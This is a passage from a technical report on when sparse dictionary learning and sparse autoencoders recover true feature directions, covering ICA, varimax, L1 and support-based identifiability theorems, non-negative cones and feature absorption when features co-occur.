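The theorem shows that the data can determine the true axes, but it doesn't guarantee that minimizing the L1 penalty will recover them. For example, uniform sizes are independent and non-Gaussian, so ICA can in principle recover the true axes, yet the L1 penalty is lower for axes rotated by 45°. This happens because, when the atoms are perpendicular, choosing the rotation with the lowest L1 penalty amounts to fitting an ICA model by maximum likelihood, assuming Laplace-distributed sources. Light-tailed sizes violate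 that assumption badly enough that the penalty is lowest at the wrong axes, and more data would only make this result more certain.

The independence assumption also fits co-occurring features poorly. In the example with 98% co-occurrence, the two features coincided about twenty times as often as independent features would. One could apply the theorem only to inputs where both are active, but their sizes would still have to be independent on those inputs, and they are not if the features share a strength. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022) discuss this situation in *Non-Independent Components Analysis* under the name "common variance models". Such models appear in image analysis, and the returns of different stocks also tend to become volatile together.

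Identifying the mixing does not require the sources to be fully independent. Mesters and Zwiernik show that restrictions on higher-order moments can identify it even when the sources share a variance. But if the sources are spherical, meaning that rotation leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the data determine the mixing only up to rotation. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) look for the weakest usable condition and replace independence with pairwise mean independence, which requires only that knowing one source does not change the expected value of another. This is enough to identify sufficiently general sources, but dropping even one of the pairwise conditions generally makes the mixing unidentifiable from the cumulants, the higher-order statistics their method uses.

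"Sufficiently general" excludes some important cases. Two independent Laplace sizes of equal variance satisfy pairwise mean independence, but so do their codes on axes rotated by 45°, because swapping the two sizes and flipping both signs reverses one code and leaves the other unchanged. Pairwise mean independence alone therefore cannot distinguish the two bases. Accordingly, Ribot and colleagues' criterion for fourth-order cumulants requires these cumulants to differ from source to source when all variances are equal. Pairwise mean independence also doesn't help with correlated sizes, because it implies zero correlation.

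### Varimax and the sparsity of factors

Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to explain test scores by a few underlying abilities, has had the same problem since the 1930s. Any rotation of the factors fits the scores equally well. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser introduced in 1958, chooses the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared factor values. When the factors have mean zero and a fixed overall variance, this is equivalent to maximising the sum of their fourth powers. Critics objected that the choice was arbitrary, and Anderson and Rubin had proved in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian.

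Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, show that the objection depends on the Gaussian assumption. Their theorem requires

- that the rows of the factor matrix, one per input, are independent draws from the same distribution
- that the factors within a row are independent of each other, though their distributions may differ
- that every factor has variance 1
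- that every factor is leptokurtic, meaning that its kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, is greater than the Gaussian value of 3.

Under these assumptions, the expected Varimax criterion is largest at the true factors and nowhere else, apart from changes of order and sign.

The pair of features shows where the number 3 comes from. For two independent, symmetric sizes with variance 1 and the same kurtosis κ, the expected sum of fourth powers after a rotation by θ is

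2κ − (κ − 3) sin² 2θ.

The varimax criterion is largest on the true axes if the kurtosis κ is above 3, equal at every angle if κ is 3, and largest at 45° if κ is below 3. Laplace sizes have a kurtosis of 6, so the criterion is 12 on the true axes and 9 at 45°. For uniform sizes, with a kurtosis of 1.8, it is 3.6 on the true axes and 4.8 at 45°. For sizes of ±1, with a kurtosis of 1, it is 2 on the true axes and 4 at 45°. Varimax and the L1 penalty therefore give the same basis in all four rows of the table, although varimax uses fourth powers and the L1 penalty uses absolute values.

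Rohe and Zeng also prove that any variable that is zero with probability above 5/6, but not always zero, is leptokurtic if its first four moments are finite. Most SAE features are inactive on nearly every input, so they seem to meet this condition. But the features must also be independent, and sparsity cannot make up for a lack of independence. Suppose two features are active on the same 5% of inputs, with independent Gaussian sizes of equal variance. Each has a kurtosis of 60, counting the zeros, and the two are uncorrelated but not independent. Every rotation scores the same, because the joint distribution of their sizes is circularly symmetric when they are active, and both are zero on all other inputs.

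Louis Thurstone, who founded this form of factor analysis, came close to stating the missing condition. Rohe and Zeng reproduce the five rules he gave in 1947 for recognising a trustworthy rotation. The third requires that, for every pair of factors, several rows have a zero for one factor and not for the other. The fifth requires that few rows have nonzero values for both. In this report's terms, he wanted solo activations and little co-occurrence. He also told analysts to plot the factors against each other and look for streaks of points radiating from the origin. He wrote that a plot evenly filled inside a circle "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

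Rohe and Zeng find such streaks in a table of which words appear in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. In the eight components they plot, Varimax aligns the streaks with the axes. A streak along an axis consists of articles in which one factor is large and the other is near zero, so the example supports Varimax for factors that often occur separately, but not for those that nearly always occur together.

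### Recovering only the subspace

If the distribution inside a group is round, the alternative is to stop looking for axes there. In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) observes that ICA identifies one-dimensional subspaces, since the length and sign of each column are arbitrary. He then allows the subspaces to have more than one dimension. This model, now usually called independent subspace analysis, assumes that sources in different groups are independent but allows any dependence within a group.

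*Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* explains that, in this model, the data determine the components only up to the order of the subspaces and an invertible transformation within each one. After whitening, which removes correlations and gives every direction the same variance, only rotations and reflections remain within the subspaces. The L1 penalty leaves the same freedom among perpendicular features with a round distribution.

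In fetal electrocardiography, for example, electrodes on a pregnant woman's abdomen record her heartbeat and the fetus's together, and each heart produces several signals that depend on one another. According to *Noninvasive Fetal Electrocardiography* (2021), no choice of components within the maternal or the fetal subspace is better than another for separating the two. The clinician needs the fetal signal as a whole, so the ambiguity does no harm.

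A subspace can also be treated as a single feature. *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images* (Hyvärinen and Hoyer, 2000) projects images onto several subspaces and makes the lengths of the projections, rather than the individual coefficients, as independent as possible. The resulting lengths respond to a pattern regardless of its phase or a small shift in position, much like complex cells in the visual cortex. Rotating the basis within a subspace doesn't change the length of a projection. In the earlier example of French and legal text, two runs gave the same input the codes (3, 1) and (2.83, −1.41). Both codes have a length of √10, or about 3.16, so the pair is equally active in both runs even though both atoms differ.

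This approach loses information if the cloud is not round. Independent Laplace sizes, for example, have recoverable axes, which a model that uses only lengths ignores. The approach also requires knowing which components belong together. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* proves that, under a condition on the entropy of the sources, one can run ordinary ICA first and then sort its components into groups. In fetal recordings, researchers sort the components using prior knowledge of what each heart's signals look like. Researchers have no such knowledge for a dictionary with a hundred thousand latents, so the groups would have to come from the codes themselves, for instance from how often the latents fire together.

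## What do the identifiability theorems require of co-occurrence?

Several theorems give conditions under which the data and the objective determine a dictionary, up to the order and the sign or scale of its atoms. Few mention co-occurrence explicitly, but each includes a condition that fails when two features always fire together. Depending on the theorem, that condition concerns either the average penalty, as in the two-feature calculation, or which sets of features appear in the data.

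### Local minima of the L1 penalty

The two-feature calculation assumed perpendicular features. Wu and Yu drop that assumption. Their true dictionary has K linearly independent atoms of length one in K dimensions, at any angles to each other. Each input activates exactly s of them, chosen at random, with independent Gaussian sizes and no noise. For each atom j, let mⱼ be the list of its cosines with the other K − 1 atoms. The true dictionary is a local minimum of the expected L1 penalty if, for every j,

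‖mⱼ‖ₛ* < 1 − (s − 1)/(K − 1).

The left side is a norm that measures how similar atom j is to the others. For s = 1 it is the largest cosine in the list, for s = K − 1 it is the list's Euclidean length, and it grows with s in between. On the right, (s − 1)/(K − 1) is the probability that another given atom is active when atom j is, so the whole right side is the probability that the other atom is inactive when atom j is active. The theorem therefore compares how similar the atoms are with how often one is active without the other. The condition is also almost necessary, because if the inequality is strictly reversed for some atom, the true dictionary is not a local minimum.

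Similarity matters because joint inputs, as calculated earlier, pull their atoms towards a right angle, and inputs on which the atoms fire apart have to hold them in place. If every pair of atoms has the same cosine μ, the left side is √s·μ for positive μ, and the condition becomes

μ√s < (K − s)/(K − 1).

Wang and colleagues show that the true dictionary is a sharp local minimum if and only if this condition holds. The bounds for ten atoms are below.

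| Active atoms, of 10 | Chance that another given atom is off when one is on | Cosine must stay below | Angle must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0° |
| 3 | 78% | 0.449 | 63° |
| 5 | 56% | 0.248 | 76° |
| 9 | 11% | 0.037 | 88° |
| 10 | 0% | nothing is identifiable | nothing is identifiable |

Going from three active atoms to nine lowers the bound by a factor of 12. The √s term accounts for a factor of only 1.7, and the loss of separate firing accounts for the remaining factor of 7. With all ten active, the codes have the round Gaussian distribution described earlier, so the data do not determine a unique dictionary.

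Wu and Yu checked the boundary by simulation with K = 10. They started an optimiser at the true dictionary, gave it 2,000 inputs at a time and measured how far it moved. For atoms that fire independently with probability p, the right side of the condition becomes 1 − p, and the optimiser began to leave the true dictionary close to the theoretical boundary. Their examples also show that occasional joint firing makes the condition stricter. Any linearly independent atoms are identifiable if exactly one is active on each input. If each of ten atoms instead fires independently with probability 0.1, one is still active on average, but the true dictionary is not a local minimum when the cosines between atoms exceed 0.9.

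Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to many other distributions of supports and sizes. Let α be the true code, and suppose that a small change to the dictionary adds Aₖⱼαⱼ to the coefficient of each other feature k. To first order, the expected L1 penalty then changes by

Σ AₖⱼBₖⱼ + Σₖ E[ |Σⱼ Aₖⱼαⱼ| · 1(αₖ = 0) ], with Bₖⱼ = E[αⱼ sign(αₖ)] − Mₖⱼ E|αⱼ|.

Here Mₖⱼ is the cosine between the two atoms, the sums skip j = k, and 1(αₖ = 0) restricts the average to inputs on which feature k is inactive. The coefficient should be zero on those inputs but no longer is, so the second term is never negative. The first term can have either sign. Its first part, E[αⱼ sign(αₖ)], measures whether the two coefficients tend to share a sign, and its second part comes from keeping the atoms at length one. The true dictionary is a sharp local minimum exactly when, for every change A, the second term is larger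 than any decrease from the first. Wang and colleagues write this condition as a dual norm of B being less than 1.

Suppose features 1 and 2 always fire together, and only A₁₂ changes. The second term is then zero, because it averages |A₁₂α₂| over inputs on which feature 1 is inactive, and feature 2 is inactive on all of them. If B₁₂ is not zero, some choice of sign for A₁₂ lowers the penalty, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum. If B₁₂ is zero, as with perpendicular atoms and independent symmetric sizes, the penalty has no slope in this direction, so the true dictionary cannot be a sharp minimum. Wang and colleagues exclude both cases by assuming that the second term is at least a fixed multiple of the size of A.

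For a single pair with independent Gaussian sizes, the condition reduces to

|μ| < P(1 off | 2 on) and |μ| < P(2 off | 1 on).

When each feature fires independently on 5% of inputs, the limit is 0.95, so the atoms can be as little as 18° apart. At 98% co-occurrence, the limit is 0.02, and the angle must be within about 1.1° of a right angle. The earlier example therefore depended on its features being exactly perpendicular. If they had been 85° apart, the L1 penalty would have had no local minimum at the true atoms, no matter how much data there was. The penalty would have fallen as the atoms moved towards a right angle, so runs with different seeds could have converged on the same slightly wrong pair.

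The conditions must hold in both directions. If French text never occurs without legal text, the legal feature has zero probability of being off when the French feature is on, so any nonzero cosine between their atoms is too large. The penalty then falls as the French atom turns towards a right angle with the legal atom, even if legal text often occurs alone.

The sign term in B matters when feature sizes are always positive. For a pair with independent positive sizes, the condition becomes |P(1 on | 2 on) − μ| < P(1 off | 2 on), and the same with the features swapped. Perpendicular features meet it only if each is on for less than half of the other's activations. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' sufficient condition for K atoms, which holds up to s = 5 for ten perpendicular atoms. Beyond that point, tilting one atom towards the other lowers the objective more on joint inputs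 than it raises it on solo ones. But the tilted pair needs negative coefficients on solo inputs, which most SAEs do not allow.

### Isolating an atom by its supports

Another group of theorems does not use the sizes of the coefficients. These theorems give conditions under which only one dictionary can reproduce the data with at most k active atoms per input.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that no two different codes with at most k active atoms produce the same input. This assumption, called the spark condition, allows more atoms than dimensions. For the proof, suppose that many inputs share a support S in the true dictionary, and that another dictionary also codes each of them with k atoms. There are finitely many possible supports, so with enough inputs, k of the inputs must also share a support in the other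 dictionary. If those k inputs are linearly independent, both supports span the same k-dimensional subspace. Once every support has such a counterpart, a combinatorial lemma shows that the atoms of the two dictionaries are the same up to order and scale.

The lemma requires every set of k atoms to occur. Four features with k = 2 give six sets, and three inputs from each are enough if the sizes are drawn at random. An SAE of the size that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, with 16,384 latents and k = 32, has about 10⁹⁹ sets. A corpus that contained them all would have no co-occurrence groups, because in every pair of features, one would often occur without the other.

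Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that far fewer supports can suffice. Their condition on the supports, the singleton intersection property, is that for every atom i

⋂ {S : S is in the family and i ∈ S} = {i}.

This condition means that i is the only atom common to all the supports that contain it. A small family of supports can satisfy it, such as the m runs of k neighbours when the m atoms are arranged in a circle or, if m = k², the 2k rows and columns when they are arranged in a square grid. The theorem also requires that each atom belong to the same number of supports in the family, that the dictionary satisfy a version of the spark condition on those supports, and that each support have more than (k − 1)·C(m, k) inputs in general position, where C(m, k) is the number of k-element sets of atoms. Under these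 conditions, the error in each recovered atom is at most proportional to the noise.

The table applies the intersection condition to four features. In the left-hand family, the features form a circle, and in the right-hand family, features 1 and 2 always occur together.

| Feature | Intersection for {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4,1} | Intersection for {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {3,4} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | {1, 2} |
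| 2 | {2} | {1, 2} |
| 3 | {3} | {3} |
| 4 | {4} | {4} |

In the right-hand family, the supports isolate features 3 and 4 but can only narrow features 1 and 2 down to their common plane. (Its supports differ in size, which the theorem does not allow, but equal sizes would not separate two features that always occur together.)

The intersection condition fails exactly when some feature i never occurs without some other feature j. In that case, replacing atom dᵢ with the unit vector along dᵢ + t·dⱼ, for any nonzero t, gives a different dictionary that reproduces every input with no more active atoms than before. Whenever feature i is active, atom j is also active, so its coefficient can be adjusted to compensate for the change. Inputs without feature i keep their codes. The intersection condition is therefore necessary for identifying the dictionary under any criterion that only counts active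 atoms. A nested pair such as French and legal text violates it just as perfect co-occurrence does.

The L1 theorem has the same requirement in another form. If active coefficients do not cancel by coincidence, Wang and colleagues' assumption holds exactly when every feature sometimes fires without each of the others. But the L1 penalty also depends on coefficient sizes, so it can sometimes determine a basis when this requirement fails. For example, if two perpendicular features always fire together and their sizes are independent and Laplace-distributed, the true atoms are still a local minimum of the penalty, though a smooth one.

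Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, study the inputs on which a feature is absent. They assume r linearly independent atoms, no noise and at most k active atoms per input. The inputs that lack feature i lie in the hyperplane spanned by the other r − 1 atoms. If the data determine all r of these hyperplanes, they also determine the atoms, since each atom lies along the line where all but one of the hyperplanes intersect. This requires the inputs to be well spread within each hyperplane. If features 1 and 2 always fire together, the inputs without feature 1 also lack feature 2 and span only r − 2 dimensions. Infinitely many hyperplanes contain these inputs, so the data cannot determine which is the right one.

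Cohen and Gillis show how much the spread of inputs matters with an example in three dimensions. They place nine inputs on three planes, three on each, so that a second set of three planes also covers all nine. Two dictionaries then explain the data equally well, which contradicts an earlier theorem by Georgiev and colleagues. Nine inputs split four, three and two across the planes determine the dictionary if no second set of three planes covers them. The two-dictionary case has probability zero if the inputs are random.

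With good spread, on the order of r³/(r − k)² inputs are enough. For r = 100 and k = 50, this is 400, up to a constant factor. An earlier theorem by Aharon and colleagues requires about 5 × 10³⁰ inputs in this case and does not apply for larger k. The expression equals r/(1 − k/r)², or r divided by the square of the share of inactive features. The sample requirement in *Dictionary Identification* has the same form, but it comes from random fluctuations in the L1 penalty rather than from geometry.

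### A theorem about pairs of sparse autoencoders

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello prove a result about two trained SAEs with the same number of latents, k of them active per input. They make four main assumptions about both SAEs.

- The reconstruction error is at most ε on every input, and ε is small enough.
- Atoms are nearly orthogonal on observed supports. For any two supports that occur, every code z on their union satisfies (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖², with δ < 1.
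- Supports vary. For every latent i, two supports occur whose only common member is i. For every pair i and j, two supports with no common member occur, one containing i and the other j.
- Coefficients vary. For every support that occurs, the codes spread over a region of positive k-dimensional volume.

They also assume that the data are bounded and that the codes are the least-squares solution on their supports. Each atom of one SAE then lies close to an atom of the other, up to sign. The distance is at most a constant that depends on δ times

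η = 2√k · ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)),

where ζ measures how varied the coefficients are. The codes match within a similar bound, and both differences go to zero as ε does.

The classical version of the orthogonality condition, the restricted isometry property, covers every possible set of k atoms, so it is impractical to check. Limiting it to supports that occur makes it measurable, but the guarantee then holds only for the distribution on which the SAEs were trained. Nelson and colleagues strengthened the condition on coefficients after the first version of the paper, because they found a gap in the proof while formalising it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They had assumed that inputs sharing a support in one SAE have varied codes, but the proof requires the codes to vary even among inputs that also share a support in the other SAE.

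The argument first matches subspaces, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof. Among the inputs with support S in one SAE, k varied inputs share a support T in the other, and low error forces the spans of S and T to lie within a small angle of each other. The proof then takes two supports that share only latent i and shows that their counterparts also share exactly one latent, which it pairs with i.

If latents i and j always fire together, every support that contains i also contains j. Then no two supports can have only i in common, and no support containing i can be disjoint from one containing j, so both parts of the assumption fail. Subspaces can still be matched, because that step does not use the assumption. The step from subspaces to atoms fails, because the subspaces for supports containing i always share at least the plane spanned by atoms i and j. The assumption fails in the same way if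 i never fires without j but j sometimes fires without i.

The assumption is stricter than the intersection condition of Garfinkle and Hillar, because it requires two supports alone to isolate a latent. The supports {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4} have only latent 1 in common, but any two of them also share another latent. In a group where most members fire at once, the assumption can fail even when no feature is inseparable from another.

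Theorem 3.2 of the same paper shows that even a fixed dictionary may not determine the codes uniquely. Its construction places four atoms in one plane. For example, suppose k = 2 and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The input (3, 4) then has the code (3, 4, 0, 0) and also the code (0, 0, 1.49, 3.73), to two decimals. Both reconstruct the input exactly with two latents, so their TopK loss is the same, although an L1 penalty would favor the second, whose L1 norm is 5.22 rather than 7. Two SAEs could therefore have the same atoms and still activate different latents on the same input.

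The theorem proves only that such dictionaries exist. The formal construction puts all the atoms in a single k-dimensional subspace, which would make a poor dictionary for a language model. The near-orthogonality condition requires the atoms in the union of the two supports to be linearly independent, so it excludes this construction when both supports occur.

### From the theorems to trained dictionaries

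The L1 theorems describe where minima lie, but not whether training reaches them. Wang and colleagues give a small region around the true dictionary in which no other dictionary has a lower penalty. For ten perpendicular atoms, one pair can rotate within this region by about 2.8° when three atoms are active at a time, and by 0.4° when nine are. Training starts much further away. Wang and colleagues also show that the true dictionary need not be the global minimum, as in the earlier example with a correlation of ±0.98. These results, like those of Cohen and Gillis, cover only dictionaries with no more atoms than dimensions, whereas SAEs usually have many more atoms than dimensions.

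Several of the conditions require only that a combination of features occurs with positive probability, so a pair with q = 10⁻⁹ satisfies them just as a pair with q = 0.002 does. In the two-feature calculation, the pull towards the true axes matched the random tilt from joint inputs at about 14,000 inputs when q was 0.002, but this would take about 6 × 10¹⁶ inputs at q = 10⁻⁹. A noiseless theorem can use even a few solo inputs because it requires exact reconstruction of each one, whereas an SAE's training loss weights them only by their share of the data.

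The theorem on pairs of SAEs also requires much lower error than current SAEs achieve. For k = 40 and inputs of length about one, its bound allows an error of at most about 0.007 on each input, even if δ = 0 and the coefficients are as varied as possible. In their experiments on Pythia, Nelson and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.148 at best, which corresponds to an error of about 0.38, more than 50 times the limit. The value of ζ that the proof guarantees is also far below the best case, because it shrinks as the number of possible supports grows, and there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible supports with 4,096 latents and k = 40.

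This limits what we can infer from disagreement between runs. If two SAEs learn different atoms, the theorem implies that at least one SAE violates at least one assumption. Ordinary SAEs already violate the error bound, so their disagreement is not evidence that the supports are too uniform. A violated assumption also doesn't imply that the runs will disagree, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The intersection condition is the exception. If it fails, a criterion based only on the number of active atoms does not determine a unique dictionary.

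The assumptions also concern the latents an SAE has learned, which can co-occur less than the underlying features do. In the earlier example with sizes of +1 or −1, an SAE with atoms at 45° to the true axes needed only one latent per input, so its two latents never fired together. Suppose the sizes still have equal magnitudes and independent signs, but their shared magnitude varies continuously within bounds. An SAE with those two atoms, signed codes and one active latent per input then meets every assumption with zero error. Any two SAEs that meet the assumptions with zero error must learn the same two atoms, even though neither atom is one of the features that generated the data.

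## What freedom remains when activations cannot be negative?

Most SAEs do not allow negative codes. Their encoders end in a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent can add its atom to the reconstruction but never subtract it. Two atoms can reach every point of their plane with signed codes, but non-negative codes limit them to the cone between their directions, with its tip at the origin. A rotated basis must keep the data inside its cone, which rules out many of the rotations that signed codes permit. As before, numbers without a named source come from direct calculation.

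### The narrowest cone

Suppose two perpendicular features, e₁ for legal text and e₂ for French, are always active together, and their sizes vary independently between 1 and 3. Neither size is more than three times the other, so every input lies between 18.4° and 71.6° from e₁. Any two atoms less than 180° apart reproduce all the inputs exactly if one lies at 18.4° or below and the other at 71.6° or above. All these pairs have the same L0 count, because each input needs both latents unless it falls exactly on an atom. They also have the same loss in a TopK SAE that allows two active latents for the pair.

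A perpendicular pair of atoms can rotate by up to 18.4° in either direction. Atoms from two runs could then differ by at most 36.9°, a cosine similarity of 0.80, which still counts as a match across seeds at a threshold of 0.7. Pairs that are not perpendicular can differ by more, because an atom may also lie far outside the true axes.

The L1 penalty breaks this tie in favor of the narrowest cone that contains the data. If an atom moves inwards and the inputs stay inside the cone, the new atom is a non-negative combination of the two old ones. Its coefficients add up to more than 1, because the sum of vectors pointing in different directions is shorter than the sum of their lengths. One unit of activation on the new atom therefore replaces more than one unit on the old ones, and the penalty decreases for every input that uses the new atom.

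In the example, the narrowest cone has the atoms (3, 1)/√10 and (1, 3)/√10, each 18.4° inside a true axis. The codes of an input add up to (a₁ + a₂)·√10/4, which is 21% less than on the true axes. The input (2, 3) has the codes (1.19, 2.77), which add up to 3.95 instead of 5. Both atoms are mixtures, one of legal text with a third as much French and the other of French with a third as much legal text. Every seed that reaches the minimum returns these same two mixtures. The inputs fill a square with sides parallel to the true axes, and ICA could use this as evidence of the axes, but the L1 minimum depends only on the two corners of the square that lie on the edges of the cone.

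The table shows how this changes with the largest ratio between the two sizes. The middle column gives the angle that a perpendicular pair can turn without changing the L0 count, which is also the angle by which the L1 penalty pulls each atom inwards.

| Largest ratio between the sizes | Angle between the data and the true axes | L1 saving of the narrowest cone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 42.3° | 29% |
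| 3 | 18.4° | 21% |
| 10 | 5.7° | 9% |
| 100 | 0.6° | 1% |

### How solo activations restore the true atoms

Inputs near the edges of the true cone force the atoms outwards, and inputs where only one feature fires lie exactly on an edge. If each feature sometimes fires alone, every cone that contains the data also contains e₁ and e₂, so the true pair spans the narrowest such cone. The argument extends to any number of linearly independent features if the dictionary has one atom for each. The features don't need to be perpendicular, whereas with signed codes, features that nearly always co-occur must be almost exactly perpendicular.

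This holds for exact reconstruction. When the objective weighs the penalty by λ against half the squared error, tilting both atoms inwards by a small angle θ saves an amount proportional to θ on joint inputs, while the added error on solo inputs grows only as θ². The minimum is therefore never exactly at the true atoms. If every active size is 1, the tilt is approximately

θ ≈ 2λ·P(both)/q (in radians).

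If two features each fire on 5% of inputs, independently of each other, the tilt at λ = 0.01 is about 0.03°. At 98% co-occurrence, minimising the full expression gives about 14°, or 2.5° if λ is ten times smaller. So a few solo activations are enough to identify the atoms in principle, but at a realistic penalty both atoms may still be visibly mixed in the same way in every run.

### Conditions from non-negative matrix factorisation

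Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a data matrix by the product of two smaller matrices, usually both without negative entries. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reviews when such a factorisation is unique up to order and scale, and describes an extension in which only one factor has to be non-negative. SAEs resemble this extension, because their atoms can have negative entries but their codes cannot.

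David Donoho and Victoria Stodden introduced an early condition, separability, to this literature in 2003. It requires each feature to have at least one input on which it alone is active. Researchers who analyse satellite images had the same idea, which they called the "pure-pixel assumption". *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) explains that this assumption requires every material in the image to have a pixel containing only that material. Geometrically, the cone spanned by the code vectors must fill the non-negative orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative.

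Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami relaxed this requirement in 2014 with the sufficiently scattered condition. For F features, the cone spanned by the codes needs to contain only the round cone

C = {z : z₁ + … + z_F ≥ √(F − 1)·‖z‖},

in the notation of *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020). According to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), C touches every face of the orthant. With three or more features it leaves out the corners, where the solo activations lie. With two features, the formula reduces to z₁ + z₂ ≥ ‖z‖, which holds everywhere in the quadrant, so the relaxed condition is no weaker than separability. A pair still needs solo activations of both its features.

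With three features, the data need not include inputs on which only one feature is active. It is enough, for example, that the data include all six cases in which one feature is absent and one of the other two is more than twice as large as the other. A nested pair, in which one feature is active only when the other is, fails the condition regardless of how many other features there are. This is because C touches the face where feature j is zero at the point where all the other features are equal, and the data can reach that point only if, for every other feature i, some inputs activate i without j. The intersection condition for supports also requires such inputs.

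The condition does not identify a dictionary by itself. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) reports Huang and colleagues' result that ordinary NMF is unique if both factors are sufficiently scattered. Atoms with negative entries cannot meet this requirement. *Blind Audio Source Separation with Minimum-Volume Beta-Divergence NMF* (2019) proves that only the codes need to be scattered if one selects the factorisation with the smallest volume. Choosing the narrowest cone is the two-dimensional version of this rule. The L1 penalty also favours narrow cones, but it depends on the average input as well as the volume, so the theorem does not automatically apply to it.

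### Three features can still rotate

The full definition in *Blind Audio Source Separation* has a second part, which excludes codes that only just fill C. Three features that are always active together show why this is needed. Suppose their codes all lie inside C, which for three features means within 35.3° of the direction (1, 1, 1). Rotating the three perpendicular atoms about that direction keeps the codes non-negative, because C is round, and leaves their sum unchanged, because the sum is √3 times the input's component along (1, 1, 1). Every such rotation therefore has the same L1 penalty on every input.

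A rotation by 60° turns the true atoms into (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3, the same set that matched none of the original atoms in the earlier three-dimensional example. An input with true codes (3, 2, 1) has codes (3, 1, 2) in the new basis. All of these codes are positive, and each set adds up to 6.

If the data fill C evenly, no tighter set of three atoms has a lower average penalty, so training runs with different seeds could produce any of these rotations. If the data form a narrower round cone, the atoms move inwards but can still rotate freely around the cone's axis. Non-negative codes with an L1 penalty therefore remove the rotational freedom of an always-active pair, but a larger group can keep it when its data form a round cone.

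### Atoms for the sum of two features

The discussion so far has assumed one atom per feature. A spare atom can lower the L1 penalty even if both features often fire alone. If (1, 1)/√2, the direction of the sum, is added to the true atoms, an input with sizes (1, 1) needs one latent instead of two, and its L1 penalty falls from 2 to √2. An input with sizes (3, 2) can use 2√2 of the sum atom and 1 of the first feature's atom, which lowers its penalty from 5 to about 3.83. The reduction is always about 0.59 times the smaller size. The L0 count falls only when the two sizes are equal, so a sum atom lowers it much less often when sizes vary.

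The post *Broken Latents* describes SAEs trained on four perpendicular features, each firing independently with probability 0.2 and always with size 1. An SAE with eight latents learned all four features, duplicated one and left two latents unused. The remaining latent represented the sum of features 0 and 1, and the separate latents for those features switched off whenever it fired. A tied SAE, whose encoder and decoder share weights, learned the four features and left the other four latents unused.

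The post does not compare seeds. But all six pairs of features were equally common in this data, so a run with another seed could just as well have learned a sum atom for features 2 and 3 instead of features 0 and 1. The two dictionaries would then differ in which of several equally good extra atoms they contain, rather than by a rotation of the same atoms.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, studied data with two sets of two features, comparable to two colours and two shapes. Each input contained one feature from each set. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions and stored the two members of each set in opposite directions. They then trained an SAE on the two-dimensional activations. Its loss was the squared error divided by the input's squared length, plus λ times the L1 penalty, with λ between 0.01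 and 1.

In this layout, four non-negative atoms in two opposite pairs are equivalent to two signed atoms, so the earlier figures for signed codes apply. Atoms along the diagonals have a sparsity penalty 29% lower than the true ones if the sizes in a pair are equal, and 5.7% lower if they are independent and uniform. The experiments broadly match this. With equal sizes, all five runs in the setting that Anders and colleagues show in detail learned atoms off the true axes, and only one run found a true feature. With independent sizes, nearly all runs learned clean diagonals across the whole range of penalties and learning rates. Different seeds thus led to the same mixture, and did so more consistently when the mixture's advantage was smaller, which Anders and colleagues found surprising.

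One form of an extra penalty on the cosines between atoms left the solution unchanged, because the four atoms were already as far apart as possible and rotating them together does not change the angles between them. Another form sometimes made atoms collapse onto each other.

With equal sizes, every input lies on one of the diagonals, so they are arguably the better description of this data. Anders and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a further test in which 75% of inputs contained only one feature. More of the lowest-loss runs then found the true features, but many runs still did not, with no clear trend in the learning rate or in λ. They attribute the composed features to the L1 penalty, but in this test, with independent uniform sizes, the penalty is 23% higher for the diagonal atoms than for the true features. The failures therefore look more like runs stuck in local minima. Results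 differ more clearly between seeds here than in the other experiments, although Anders and colleagues did not match atoms between runs.

### A child feature that fires only with its parent

In many natural hierarchies, a child feature always occurs with its parent, but the parent can occur without the child. The token "short" always starts with S, but most tokens that start with S are not "short". Let e₁ be the parent feature, "starts with S", and e₂ the child feature, "short". If each feature has size 1 when active, the inputs lie either along e₁ or along the diagonal between e₁ and e₂. The narrowest cone then has the correct parent atom, but its other atom is the sum of parent and child. On inputs with both features, only the sum's latent needs to fire.

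Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this outcome feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features of size 1. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 fired only alongside feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was active, and the atom for feature 1 became the sum of the two feature directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features correctly.

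They also prove that absorption lowers the penalty. Their proof changes the child's atom gradually from e₂ to e₂ + δe₁, with δ rising from 0 to 1, and adjusts the encoder so that reconstruction stays perfect. The L1 penalty on a joint input then falls from 2 to 2 − δ. Part of this saving arises because the new atom is longer than 1. If the atom keeps unit length, the penalty is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²),

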